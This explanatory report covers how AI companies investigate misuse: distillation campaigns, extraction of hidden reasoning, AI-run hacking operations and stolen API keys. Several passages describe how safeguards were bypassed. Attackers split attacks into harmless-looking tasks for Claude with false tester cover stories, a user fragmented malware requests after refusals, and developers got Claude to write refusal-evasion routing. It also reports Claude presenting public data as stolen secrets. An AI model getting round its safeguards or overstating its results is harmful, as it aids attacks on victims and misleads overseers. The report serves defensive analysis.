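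The largest campaign was Alibaba's. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to it between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about nine times the total for all three laboratories in February. The Hong Kong news report *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (unwire.hk, 2026) adds that every request contained a fixed instruction meant to make Claude write out its reasoning, which Alibaba then used to train three versions of its Qwen models. Once investigators know the wording of a fixed instruction, software can easily search for it.

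Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' live requests to Claude and kept the answers as training data, a method that is harder to recognise. In ten days, Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers to the customers as Kimi's. DeepSeek selected customers who used programming tools such as Claude Code, and passed their requests to Claude Opus. unwire.hk reports over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

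Forwarded questions come from real people, so they lack the repetition that exposed the February campaigns. PRADA had the same difficulty detecting attacks that used natural pictures. Forwarding also endangers the distiller's customers, who never chose to send anything to Anthropic. The forwarded text included working login details for an organisation linked to Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic could report this only because its staff or software had read the text, so monitoring a distiller can involve reading its customers' secrets.

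Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, made over 3.4 million exchanges through just 273 accounts in June and July. It first targeted Claude Fable's hacking skills, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 when Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu used American models' hacking skills to develop GLM-5.3. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable hacking model yet among those whose weights anyone can download. Neither the claim nor the assessment shows how much of that ability came from Claude. Banning the accounts that helped to train a student model no longer protects anyone from it once people have downloaded it.

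Anthropic attributed a smaller campaign of over 400,000 exchanges to Xiaomi. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax was using a reseller network run by a shell company, and that SenseTime had bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors.

### The agencies' advisory and the denials

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Five of the companies also appear in Anthropic's report, and the sixth is StepFun.

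Some details in the agencies' account are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek took data from between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August, so GPT-5 cannot have contributed to R1, though a later version of V3 could have used it. The agencies also state that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June before Anthropic withdrew it until 1 July, and Moonshot was already answering accusations about K3 in July. Anthropic's own report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and unwire.hk connects Zhipu, rather than Moonshot, with Fable. These discrepancies do not disprove the main accusation, but the agencies' lists of copied models need independent confirmation.

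A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry called the American accusations groundless. Moonshot denied creating K3 by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial covers only K3, so it could be true even if the company had collected Claude's answers for other purposes.

### OpenAI's July case and protected reasoning

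Protected reasoning often contains steps that the final answer leaves out, which makes it valuable for training another model. Providers hide it from users, but the model may need it again on the next turn. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI gives the reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with each request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it.

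OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to open these blocks. The operators manipulated conversations so that a model would reproduce the hidden reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption. In some cases, they first carried an encrypted block from one conversation into another. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. The researchers reported these to the companies and, after all three acknowledged the report, could no longer carry out the same attacks.

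The campaign began at a low volume on 1 July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Its investigators then looked for related prompts and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI says it had fully disrupted by 28 July. Banning only the accounts behind the 16,000 requests would have left most of the cluster in place.

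OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people "associated with" Moonshot, who may have been acting without the company's instructions. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the operators worked together, and did not say how many users the core cluster contained, which models the operators had targeted or how many requests succeeded. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This is plausible, since the evidence could show the operators which traces to remove next time, but it leaves the public relying on a competitor's unverified claim.

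Anthropic's September report gives some support to OpenAI's account. It describes Moonshot storing Claude's sealed reasoning and getting Claude to restore it in new sessions, which closely resembles what OpenAI observed. Reports from two companies are stronger evidence than a report from one, but the companies exchange information about suspects and may have influenced each other's conclusions.

OpenAI also tested how much access to protected reasoning helps a student model. It trained two copies of the same student on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. One copy received the exact reasoning, and the other received what a normal user gets, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first stage of training.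 After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and with less it fell behind the other copy. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills. The results also show that a student model can learn a good deal from the text that every paying customer receives.

### Why limits on single accounts miss these campaigns

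Most services limit how much one account can use, but this does little against a distillation campaign because the requests are spread over so many accounts. According to the published figures, the February campaign averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts). In OpenAI's case, the average user sent no more than four requests in two days.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts or users | Average for each |
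|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February report | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670, over an unstated period |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | up to 4 in two days |
| Moonshot's forwarded customers | nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 in ten days |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 273 | about 12,500 in June and July |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | up to about 850 in one day |

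Limiting each account to 1,000 exchanges a day would not have stopped the average account in any of these campaigns. A limit of 100 would have caught Alibaba's and Zhipu's accounts, but also many programmers whose coding assistants send hundreds of requests on a working day. Alibaba could also have stayed within the lower limit by spreading its busiest day over 30,000 accounts, not far above the number in the reseller network with more than 20,000.

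Use varied widely between accounts. In the February case, Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each. Other accounts must have sent far fewer than 670. A provider that looked only for the busiest accounts would therefore have found only part of each network.

A provider can detect a campaign more easily by counting similar requests across all accounts than by counting each account's requests. Two requests a day from one user attract no attention, but 8,000 requests a day with the same unusual structure do, whichever accounts send them. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend comparing what an account pays with how much it uses, and looking for new accounts that run at their maximum from the start. A distiller already knows what it wants, so it can skip the few trials that most new customers begin with.

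Honest customers can also match these signals. A shop that uses a model to sort 50,000 complaints will send the same template 50,000 times, and a company that moves a finished product from another provider will reach full volume on its first day. Unlike distillers, these customers usually have no reason to hide, so they can send everything from one account, under their own name and with a contract. Signs of concealment, such as thousands of accounts with false identities and a shared payment method, are therefore better evidence of distillation than high volume is.

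### Bans and stricter sign-up

When OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that in 2026 OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week to counter distillation campaigns. If OpenAI banned accounts one at a time, the reseller could replace each one and learn from each ban which behavior to change.

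KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes less than two hours after an operation began. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, a campaign would collect up to 250,000 exchanges in two hours, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in the whole February case. New campaigns probably start more slowly, though, and a distiller that loses its accounts every few hours has to keep buying new ones.

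Both companies have also made sign-up harder. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes resellers most often use to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and small companies now have to prove more about themselves, which burdens the people the programmes are meant to help, but looser checks would leave resellers with a cheap supply of accounts.

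Bans cost the provider money as well, since distillers are often paying customers. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The lost revenue gives the company a short-term financial reason to overlook distillation, which makes its accusations somewhat more credible. But Anthropic also supports export controls against China and uses the campaigns to argue for them.

### Restricting the reuse of protected reasoning

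Providers can also make the sealed blocks useless outside the conversation that produced them. In GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, OpenAI ties the reasoning to the conversation's history. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards all the reasoning after it. Older OpenAI models with weaker protections can no longer read the new models' blocks.

Anthropic introduced similar limits model by model. Developer accounts opened since 31 August cannot change certain parts of an earlier conversation when they use Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning from it. These controls work even against accounts that look normal, because they don't depend on recognising an attacker. But they apply to everyone, and some developers had to rewrite software that edited old messages for legitimate reasons.

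A second layer looks for attempts to make the model reveal its reasoning. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier for this, as it does for weapons questions. OpenAI trains its models to recognise such attempts and uses classifiers to check both the input and the output. The output checks include text that the model sends to outside tools, because reasoning could leak that way without appearing in the answer. It is hard to block these attempts without also blocking legitimate requests, such as a mathematics teacher asking for every step of a proof. OpenAI says its models still explain their work when a user has a legitimate reason to ask.

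### The companies' own results

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a narrower version of the claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Distillers can also train on Claude's ordinary answers, and a fall in reasoning tokens doesn't show that they are collecting fewer of those answers.

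A campaign that would have collected 10 million reasoning traces would still get 1 million after a 90% cut, but only 100,000 after a 99% cut. Whether that is enough to train a good student model depends on the skill. If Interconnects is right about how uneven the gains are, a modest amount of data may be enough for some skills.

Anthropic made the measurement on its own platform, and no outsider has audited it. An audit might not solve another problem, which is that Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If distillers found a method that its systems did not detect, the measured amount would fall while the true amount rose. Distillers may also have moved to other providers, which would be a success for Anthropic but would not reduce the copying of American models as a whole. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic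 does not know how long the protections will hold.

OpenAI's figures come from a test instead of live traffic. Six AI models played the attacker and adapted their attempts to the responses they received.

| What the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards | Average attempts for one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | from about 2 to 500 |
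| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | from about 4 to 110 |

This is a better test than a fixed list of known attacks, because the attackers could learn. But it compares two different models as well as two sets of safeguards, so some of the improvement could come from the newer model.

The last column assumes that attempts succeed independently, but attackers reuse methods that work. If 499 methods out of 500 always failed and one always succeeded, the average success rate would also be 0.2%, but an attacker who found the working method could repeat it thousands of times until OpenAI noticed. The low average therefore protects OpenAI only if monitoring can detect a sudden rise in one kind of request.

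### False positives and charges for blocked queries

Anthropic says its classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1%. Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day, and 3 million of them belong to a campaign as large as Alibaba's at its peak. A classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would block 2.85 million hostile exchanges and about 1 million harmless ones. Its precision would be 74%, compared with 0.9% in the earlier example, where attacks were much rarer.

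If the attackers then gave up and their traffic fell by 99%, the same classifier would still block about 1 million harmless exchanges a day, but only 28,500 hostile ones. Its precision would drop below 3%. As the defence deters more attackers, honest people make up a larger share of those it blocks, unless the provider relaxes it.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by filters with a false positive rate below 0.1%. If one attempt in 500 succeeds and every attempt is charged, the attacker pays for 500 attempts to get a single piece of reasoning. An honest customer with 100,000 requests a day could also pay for up to 100 wrongly blocked ones, and more if its work resembles extraction, but it can see the charges on its bill and complain.

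### Altered answers

NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copied data less valuable. A provider might leave out useful steps or introduce mistakes. Unlike blocking, this does not alert the attackers, who may spend weeks training a student model on poor data before they find out.

An honest customer who gets altered answers by mistake does not find out either. In the example above, about a quarter of the flagged exchanges were harmless on the busiest day, and nearly all were harmless after the attackers had left. A blocked programmer can appeal or use another model, but one who receives subtly worse code may put it into a product and have no reason to suspect the provider when it fails. Researchers' objections had already led Anthropic to abandon its hidden restrictions on Fable 5.

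Attackers can notice the change more easily than honest customers can. The agencies report that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A distiller that collects millions of answers can compare them across accounts or against another provider's model, while an ordinary customer has only one answer to go on.

Forwarding makes the problem worse because when Moonshot passes a Kimi user's question to Claude, an altered answer reaches that user as well as Moonshot's training data. The user could be asking about a medicine and would not know that Claude was involved.

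Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. If that is possible, a provider could apply the safeguards to all traffic without identifying attackers. A provider that deliberately adds mistakes to outputs would first have to be almost certain that each account it targets belongs to an attacker, and it could then ban the account instead.

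### Sharing indicators between companies

Each company may see only a small part of a large campaign. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one connection). Some aggregators automatically hide information about the end user. When one route stops working, the distillers' software automatically switches to another.

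The advisory's third recommendation is therefore that companies compare what they observe. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI passed its July findings to government channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. It also worked with outside providers to stop accounts whose traffic ran through those providers' services. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes the wider effort by rival American companies to cooperate.

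Four requests from a network address are weak evidence of extraction, but a provider has reason to examine them if another provider has linked that address to 50,000 extraction attempts. Warnings about a method can stay useful for longer than warnings about addresses, which attackers can change within hours. OpenAI said that other companies' models could have the same weakness in how they handle sealed reasoning, so its report gave those companies something specific to check.

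Sharing indicators also spreads mistakes. Many people may use one reseller's address, including some who only want help with an essay. If each company treats another's indicator as proof, someone wrongly suspected by one company could lose access to several services, and it would be hard to find out which company made the mistake. Companies can avoid most of this harm by treating a shared indicator as a reason to investigate, and requiring evidence from their own service before banning anyone.

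### Conversations that distillers buy

SenseTime's case is the hardest for a provider to detect. A laboratory that buys records of Claude conversations from a data vendor does not need to send Anthropic any requests. The conversations may have come from thousands of people who were asking ordinary questions and had no part in the copying, so their traffic would contain no template, coordinated timing or link to the laboratory. A reseller can easily collect such records because all its customers' conversations pass through its servers.

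Anthropic's monitoring cannot measure this trade, so the 90 to 99% cut that Anthropic reports does not account for it. The trade could grow as direct extraction becomes harder. Restrictions on protected reasoning still limit what a buyer gets, because an ordinary conversation record contains the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning. To limit the trade further, a provider has to rely on methods other than traffic analysis, such as investigating the vendors, closing the resellers that supply them, and enforcing its contracts in court.

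## Investigating misuse by hackers: the espionage campaign of September 2025

Volume helps expose a copying campaign, but hackers can do great damage from a few accounts. They also make many of the same requests as penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weak points. Telling the two apart often requires a threat-intelligence investigation, in which the provider's staff start from a suspicious account, reconstruct what the user was trying to do, and look for connected accounts and victims.

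According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and believes this was the first documented large cyberattack that ran mostly without human intervention.

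### How the attackers divided the work

The group built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write software and run commands. A person entered a target, and the program split the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the copies of Claude lacked the wider context because the program kept track of the whole attack. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

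Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimates that each hacking campaign needed perhaps four to six critical human decisions.

### Ten days of investigation

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. It says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but does not say which system detected it or how long the group had been active by then. The cover story had worked long enough for the campaign to start.

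Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation, and used Claude to analyse what Anthropic calls enormous amounts of data. These records were probably more informative than most, because Claude had written up each attack for the hackers as it worked, listing the systems it found and the passwords and data it took. But the records were also unreliable, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. An investigator who believed all these claims would have counted too many break-ins. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the roughly 30 attempts had succeeded.

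Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, before it understood the whole campaign. During the same ten days, it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Early bans can warn the attackers, as in copying campaigns, but when an intruder is inside a company's systems, each day of waiting may mean more stolen data. Anthropic does not give the dates of individual bans or warnings, or the number of accounts. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after first detecting it, and said it had improved its classifiers for hacking and was prototyping an early-warning system for autonomous attacks.

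### Telling an attack from a security test

Few of the signals Anthropic describes would separate this group from a penetration tester.

| Signal | What Anthropic observed | Would a paid test look different? |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second | Hardly, because testers automate their work too |
| Tools | Mostly open-source testing software | No |
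| Order of tasks | Scanning, break-in, password theft, then bulk copying of data | Only towards the end, since a tester rarely needs to copy whole databases |
| Targets | About 30 organisations in several countries | Yes, because a tester has each target's permission |
| Use of the data | Claude sorted it by its value as intelligence | Yes, because a tester only has to show that an intruder could reach it |

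Anthropic cites the request rate as evidence that a program was running the operation, but the rate doesn't show that the program's owner was a criminal. Anthropic's post first claimed thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Another signal was that far more data went into Claude than came out as text. Anthropic took this to mean that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. But a law firm that has Claude sort an archive would produce the same imbalance.

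The best evidence of an attack, as opposed to an authorized security test, is that the customer both had many unrelated targets and was interested in what their data contained. Proof of the targets' permission would settle the question, but the provider's logs don't contain it. The provider has to ask the customer for proof or contact the target. If the target doesn't know about a test, contacting it also warns it of a possible attack.

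Anthropic did not publish the network addresses, payment details or account links that it used. It also did not name the victims or publish the evidence that a state was behind the group. China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

### Critics ask for evidence

Security researchers objected that they could do little with the report. Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who criticised the report's "complete lack of IoCs" (indicators of compromise). He added that there should be almost no practical consequences for defenders, since existing defences probably recognise open-source hacking tools.

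If Beaumont is right about the tools, a list of their file hashes would have added little. The addresses of the attackers' servers would have been more useful, because any company could have searched its logs for them. Anthropic shared information privately with affected organisations, industry partners and authorities. That doesn't help a victim that Anthropic failed to identify, such as one the group attacked without Claude.

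The second dispute was over how autonomous the attack had been. Anthropic says Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises the doubts of several independent experts. They accepted that AI speeds up tasks such as reading logs, but in their experience agents still needed a person's help to complete jobs with many steps. Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card dismissed the announcement as marketing, and The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to bring about regulation that would destroy open-source models.

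Others thought the report confirmed what they already feared. CyberScoop points out that researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier in 2025 that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Their work makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but it cannot show how much of the attack GTG-1002's operators carried out themselves.

The 80 to 90% figure is hard to check because Anthropic does not say what it measures. Anthropic gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the human part took 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore did about 1% to 14% of the work in these examples, measured by time, while Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10 to 20%. Anthropic's estimate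 may include choosing targets, or it may measure something other than time.

A share of the effort is also a poor measure of who was indispensable. An expert who spends ten minutes discarding Claude's false findings can determine whether an attack works. Anthropic had itself conceded that these errors remain an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, so its position was closer to the critics' than the headlines suggested.

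### What the September 2026 report adds

Anthropic's report of September 2026, the source of several copying cases in the previous section, gives defenders much more usable detail. It lists indicators for several hacking groups, including network addresses, and names the malicious programs that one group used. WDBO notes that it also contains snippets of malicious code and of the prompts. In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage group, GTG-20006, tampered with the guest Wi-Fi of hotels to reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Microsoft had described the same method in July, which supports the report's account.

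The new report adds no indicators for GTG-1002 and still does not explain the 80 to 90% figure. It also calls that campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, although Anthropic had expressed high confidence in 2025. This may just be loose wording. Anthropic still does not say what first drew its attention to the main hacking cases, though it does for several propaganda campaigns. One of those investigations began with a tip from OpenAI about a user in Kenya who had returned after a ban, and another with a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

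GTG-20006 also shows why lists of indicators quickly lose their value. The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if one did, rewrote the program until it went undetected. A published file hash would stop matching after the next rewrite. A company may do better to look for unfamiliar devices registering with its staff accounts, a step this group had automated.

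### Students with a team of agents

Late in 2025, an operation like GTG-1002's could still be taken for the work of a well-funded state. By September 2026, Anthropic had found similar methods among lone political activists and criminals as well as spies, partly because anyone can now download ready-made software for running groups of attacking agents. Skill is therefore a poor clue to who is behind an attack. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they orchestrate the work rather than by technical skill. It updated its classifiers and probes in response.

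The group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 is an example. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including several governments.

Anthropic describes a lead agent that divided the work among many others running in parallel. Some searched security products and network equipment for unknown weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in a laboratory. One such process found more than a dozen possible weaknesses in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public documents, including American military publications, on a schedule. Much of this work continued while the students were away.

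The group also broke into real systems. It took bulk student data from an education company, reached a retailer's production systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic states that the group's hands-on attacks targeted only victims in China. This is hard to reconcile with the attack on the Southeast Asian agency unless the agents carried it out on their own.

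Between sessions, the students saved their target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that the agents could resume where they had stopped. This probably helped the investigators too, because GTG-10007's agents had to read the overall plan back in, and anything Claude reads passes through Anthropic's systems. GTG-1002's program, by contrast, had kept its overall plan away from Claude. Anthropic banned GTG-10007's accounts and set up extra monitoring to catch the group if it returned.

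### Malware built from harmless-looking pieces

Another case in the same report shows how misuse can get past the safeguards. An Iranian user, GTG-30006, worked through free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. The user aimed to spy on people inside Iran, using fake login pages and a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots.

Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were openly malicious. The user then broke the projects into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions, where the safeguards worked less consistently. This produced a working set of surveillance tools. Anthropic does not say how it eventually found the accounts, but it banned them, used the case to improve its safeguards and shared its findings with companies and public bodies.

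The refusals were a sign of misuse. A request for a login form is usually harmless, but it is more suspicious when Claude has just refused to make the same user a fake antivirus login page. A monitor that keeps a history for each user could connect the two requests, but only after somebody had linked the 16 organisations.

In other cases, the content contains nothing that a classifier would flag. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the project was about weakening a virus, even though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The account, however, looked suspicious. Its owner had created it with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and logged in through proxies (servers that hide a user's location)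 that a banned network of accounts had also used. More than a dozen unrelated customers turned out to be sharing the account.

This kind of account evidence identifies people who hide, and many of them are harmless. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

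### Following an operation onto other platforms

To learn whether a user carried out a plan, investigators have to look for traces outside the provider's logs. OpenAI has published cases where its investigators did this since 2024. The clearest example in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concerns propaganda rather than hacking, but the method is the same.

In mid-October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included fake accounts, complaints attributed to invented foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign with much the same themes. That campaign had evidently gone ahead without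 ChatGPT's help.

The status report mentioned a hashtag that means "right-wing symbiont". Investigators searched for this odd phrase and found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, next to cartoons attacking Takaichi. Many of the accounts had been created in the same weeks. In November, a version in more natural Japanese appeared with the same cartoons, and one YouTube channel used both versions, which suggests that the operators had corrected their slogan.

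Other evidence linked the campaign to older ones. An X account that used the hashtag had insulted a Chinese dissident and a human rights group in January, and the ChatGPT user's reports listed both as targets. The user had also described a website with a phrase that matched the logo of a site OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda network.

A user who writes about a campaign may only have read about it, but the draft plan came about two weeks before the status report and had a similar structure, so coincidence is unlikely. The user's claims of hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts are much weaker evidence, because officials who report on their own work have a motive to exaggerate. The posts that OpenAI found had hardly any audience, and no video on the YouTube channel had more than four views.

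OpenAI banned the account, which took away a tool the operators used for editing. The ban could not stop the campaign, because the posts that investigators found did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, and the user's reports mentioned Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own computers. Social media companies probably did the campaign more harm, since they removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, according to the user.

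If OpenAI had banned the user immediately after the refusal, it would not have learned that the campaign had gone ahead. The user still had access about two weeks later. Leaving a suspect's account open can be worthwhile if the provider refuses the harmful requests and investigators learn more from the other requests. It is much harder to justify when the suspect is using the model to break into somebody's network.

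### What a ban achieves

A biology case from 2026 shows what determined users do after a ban. In May, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the work, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

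The platform behind the request gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. It sent their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed other AI companies and governments.

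The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform further through consumer subscriptions under new names. The new version sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The developers tested it with prompts that Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Claude had written much of this code because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

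The operator lost accounts and relays in the ban, and the researchers still had to do without Claude on the most sensitive questions. How much that matters depends on how good the other model is. If it is much weaker, they get less help. If it is nearly as good, the main effect is that Anthropic can no longer observe them and another company has to, which is why the warning to other AI companies mattered.

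A ban also comes too late for anything the user has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop, for the country's intelligence service, a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with a local model, and Anthropic acknowledges that closing the account did not affect it.

### Verified access for professionals

Verified access programmes, such as OpenAI's for security professionals and Anthropic's for life scientists, relax some restrictions for customers who prove who they are and what work they do. This spares honest professionals some of the refusals and bans meant for attackers.

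Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that classifiers alone cannot separate the two groups. It now favours filtering the most dangerous material, with programmes that give trusted users access for beneficial work. To decide whom to trust, it wants evidence about both the account and the institution behind it. It also wants to retain data so that it can detect misuse after granting access.

GTG-1002's operators only had to claim that they worked for security firms. A programme that asked the firms to confirm this would have made the lie much harder to sustain. It would have been less effective against the student in Changsha, whose internship at a security company was real. A record of earning bug bounties does not prove good intentions either. One criminal claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted.

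Identity checks can also fail. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, got fraudulent accounts through the automated identity checks of trading and shopping sites. It also tricked real people into completing a check and then took over their verified sessions. Anthropic has observed groups trying to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes. An intruder who steals a verified customer's key may also get that customer's extra permissions.

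For these reasons, verification can't replace monitoring. A provider could, for example, ask penetration testers to register the systems they have permission to test, and compare that list with the systems their agents contact. If an account registered to test a bank in Leeds started scanning a foreign ministry, the provider would have grounds to suspend it at once, whether the tester had lied or somebody had stolen the account's key.

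## Stolen access to AI services: Microsoft and Storm-2139

A stolen key lets an intruder skip sign-up and identity checks. In July 2024, Microsoft found strangers using its customers' keys to make sexual images of celebrities. This led to the company's first lawsuit over harmful AI content. The court filings describe the trade in stolen access in detail, although no court has tested most of their claims.

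### Why a stolen key is worth money

Providers usually charge by use and bill whoever owns the key. A thief who resells access therefore has very low costs and can easily charge less than the provider. The key's owner may also be blamed at first, because the provider's records link every forbidden request to the owner's account.

Some buyers want free computing power for their own crimes. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer loads it with stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, and the keys' owners pay while it searches other people's systems for weaknesses. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight, the security company that studied the forum, could not verify this.

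A low price doesn't prove that access is stolen. One reseller in the same article charged $0.053 per million input tokens for the GLM model, while the official price was $1.12. But anyone can download GLM and run it, so the reseller may have had cheaper computers.

Many keys leak by accident, such as when a programmer writes a key into a program and then publishes the program on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that keys now also leak through Claude Code's settings files. When a user permanently approves a command, Claude Code saves the whole command in a settings file, including any password or key in it. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in such files on GitHub, and keys for AI models were among the most common kinds.

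Thieves also break into gateways, because one gateway may hold keys for several providers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks in which intruders collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency on servers running the gateway program LiteLLM.

### How Microsoft found the group

According to Microsoft, its AI incident team noticed the first stolen key on a Friday afternoon in July. Someone was using it to get around the safeguards on an image generator. The team revoked the key, but soon saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board and called for a company-wide response.

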